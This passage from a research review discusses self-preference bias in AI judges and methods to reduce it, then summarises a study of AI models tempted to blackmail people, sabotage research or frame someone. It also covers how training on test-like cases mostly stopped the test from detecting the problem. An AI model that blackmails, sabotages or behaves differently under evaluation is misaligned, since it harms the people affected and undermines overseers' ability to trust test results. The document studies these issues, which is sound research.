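The new prompt reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in the four models that received it. LongCat's fell by 70%, so the average reduction for the other three was much smaller. The prompt requires the judges to make more decisions, which takes more computing. Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good at recognising the better answer, but they checked this on pairs of answers at least 2.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. They could have missed a decline on closer pairs.

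Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias. It chose its own answers in 19% of the equal pairs, against a baseline of 42%. Three other models that were good at spotting better answers also clearly disfavoured their own work. A fair method would have to make Claude choose its own answers more often, but none of these models was among the four that received the new prompt. It is therefore unclear whether the prompt makes judgements fairer in general or only makes models choose their own answers less often.

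Another approach is to make a model's work harder for it to recognise. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer questions about long texts and then choose between their own answer and another model's, each with an explanation. Before each choice, a separate model replaced two words in the judging model's answer with synonyms. When the judging model's own answer was wrong, this change made it more likely to choose the right one. For example, Mistral-Small-24B chose correctly 34% of the time instead of 27%, and Kimi K2 32% instead of 29%.

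The judges also kept most of their justified preferences for their own answers. Across all cases with exactly one right answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with changes ranging from −2.8 points (DeepSeek-V3) to +5.4 points.

Mahbub and Feng expected an even better result from having the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in its own style. Instead, self-preference increased. Without differences in style, the judges apparently relied more on which answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng conclude that removing self-preference completely would require a judge to ignore its own beliefs about what is correct.

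Hiding the author or moving an answer into the user's turn avoids the gap without closing it. The model keeps whatever bias it has, and the bias can return once the model knows whose work it is judging. That doesn't matter when someone only needs a fair ranking of two summaries. But neither method helps a parent who asks the assistant "can I rely on you for medicines?", because the question is about the assistant itself.

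### Passing the test without changing the habit

Training a model on thousands of matched pairs might close the gap in the matched-pair test, but Anthropic's experience with a different fault suggests caution about that result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

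The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much material it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Its main effect was that the developers could no longer use that test to detect the problem.

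Training on a much smaller set of examples worked as well on the test and better in the audits. Each example was a conversation in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the team left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues found that practice in judging other people's dilemmas improved what the model did in its own, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach a common standard. However, they measured conduct and didn't ask the model to rate itself. To study self-ratings, a developer could train a model only on judgements of other agents' work and then test whether it judges its own work any better. Any improvement couldn't come from phrases the model had learned to say about itself.

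In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a story about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story was not called Claude. The effects of training for fair self-assessment could depend on the name in the same way, which is a reason to test under other names too.

The studies of self-judgement ran few of the checks that would separate a common standard from scripted modesty:

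| Method | Does the model keep favourable verdicts it deserves? | Does the effect extend to new material? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' training | Only overall accuracy reported | Yes, but with no known causes |
| Training on the model's own record | Not tested | Rarely |
| Steering vectors | Often not | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues' prompt | Not tested | Not tested |

None of them reports giving the changed model a false name, and none tests whether good and bad news of equal strength change its self-assessment by the same amount.

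Li and colleagues' training also never had the model judge something it had just written, because Qwen-2.5-7B produced the failures in their data. Leniency is likely to be strongest in that case, since Khullar and colleagues found their largest effect there. The same method could test this case directly. An experimenter could have the trained model answer new financial questions, keep its real failures, and ask it for the cause of each one twice, once with the answer in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's message. Because the evidence determines the cause, the experimenter would know which verdict was wrong whenever the two differed.
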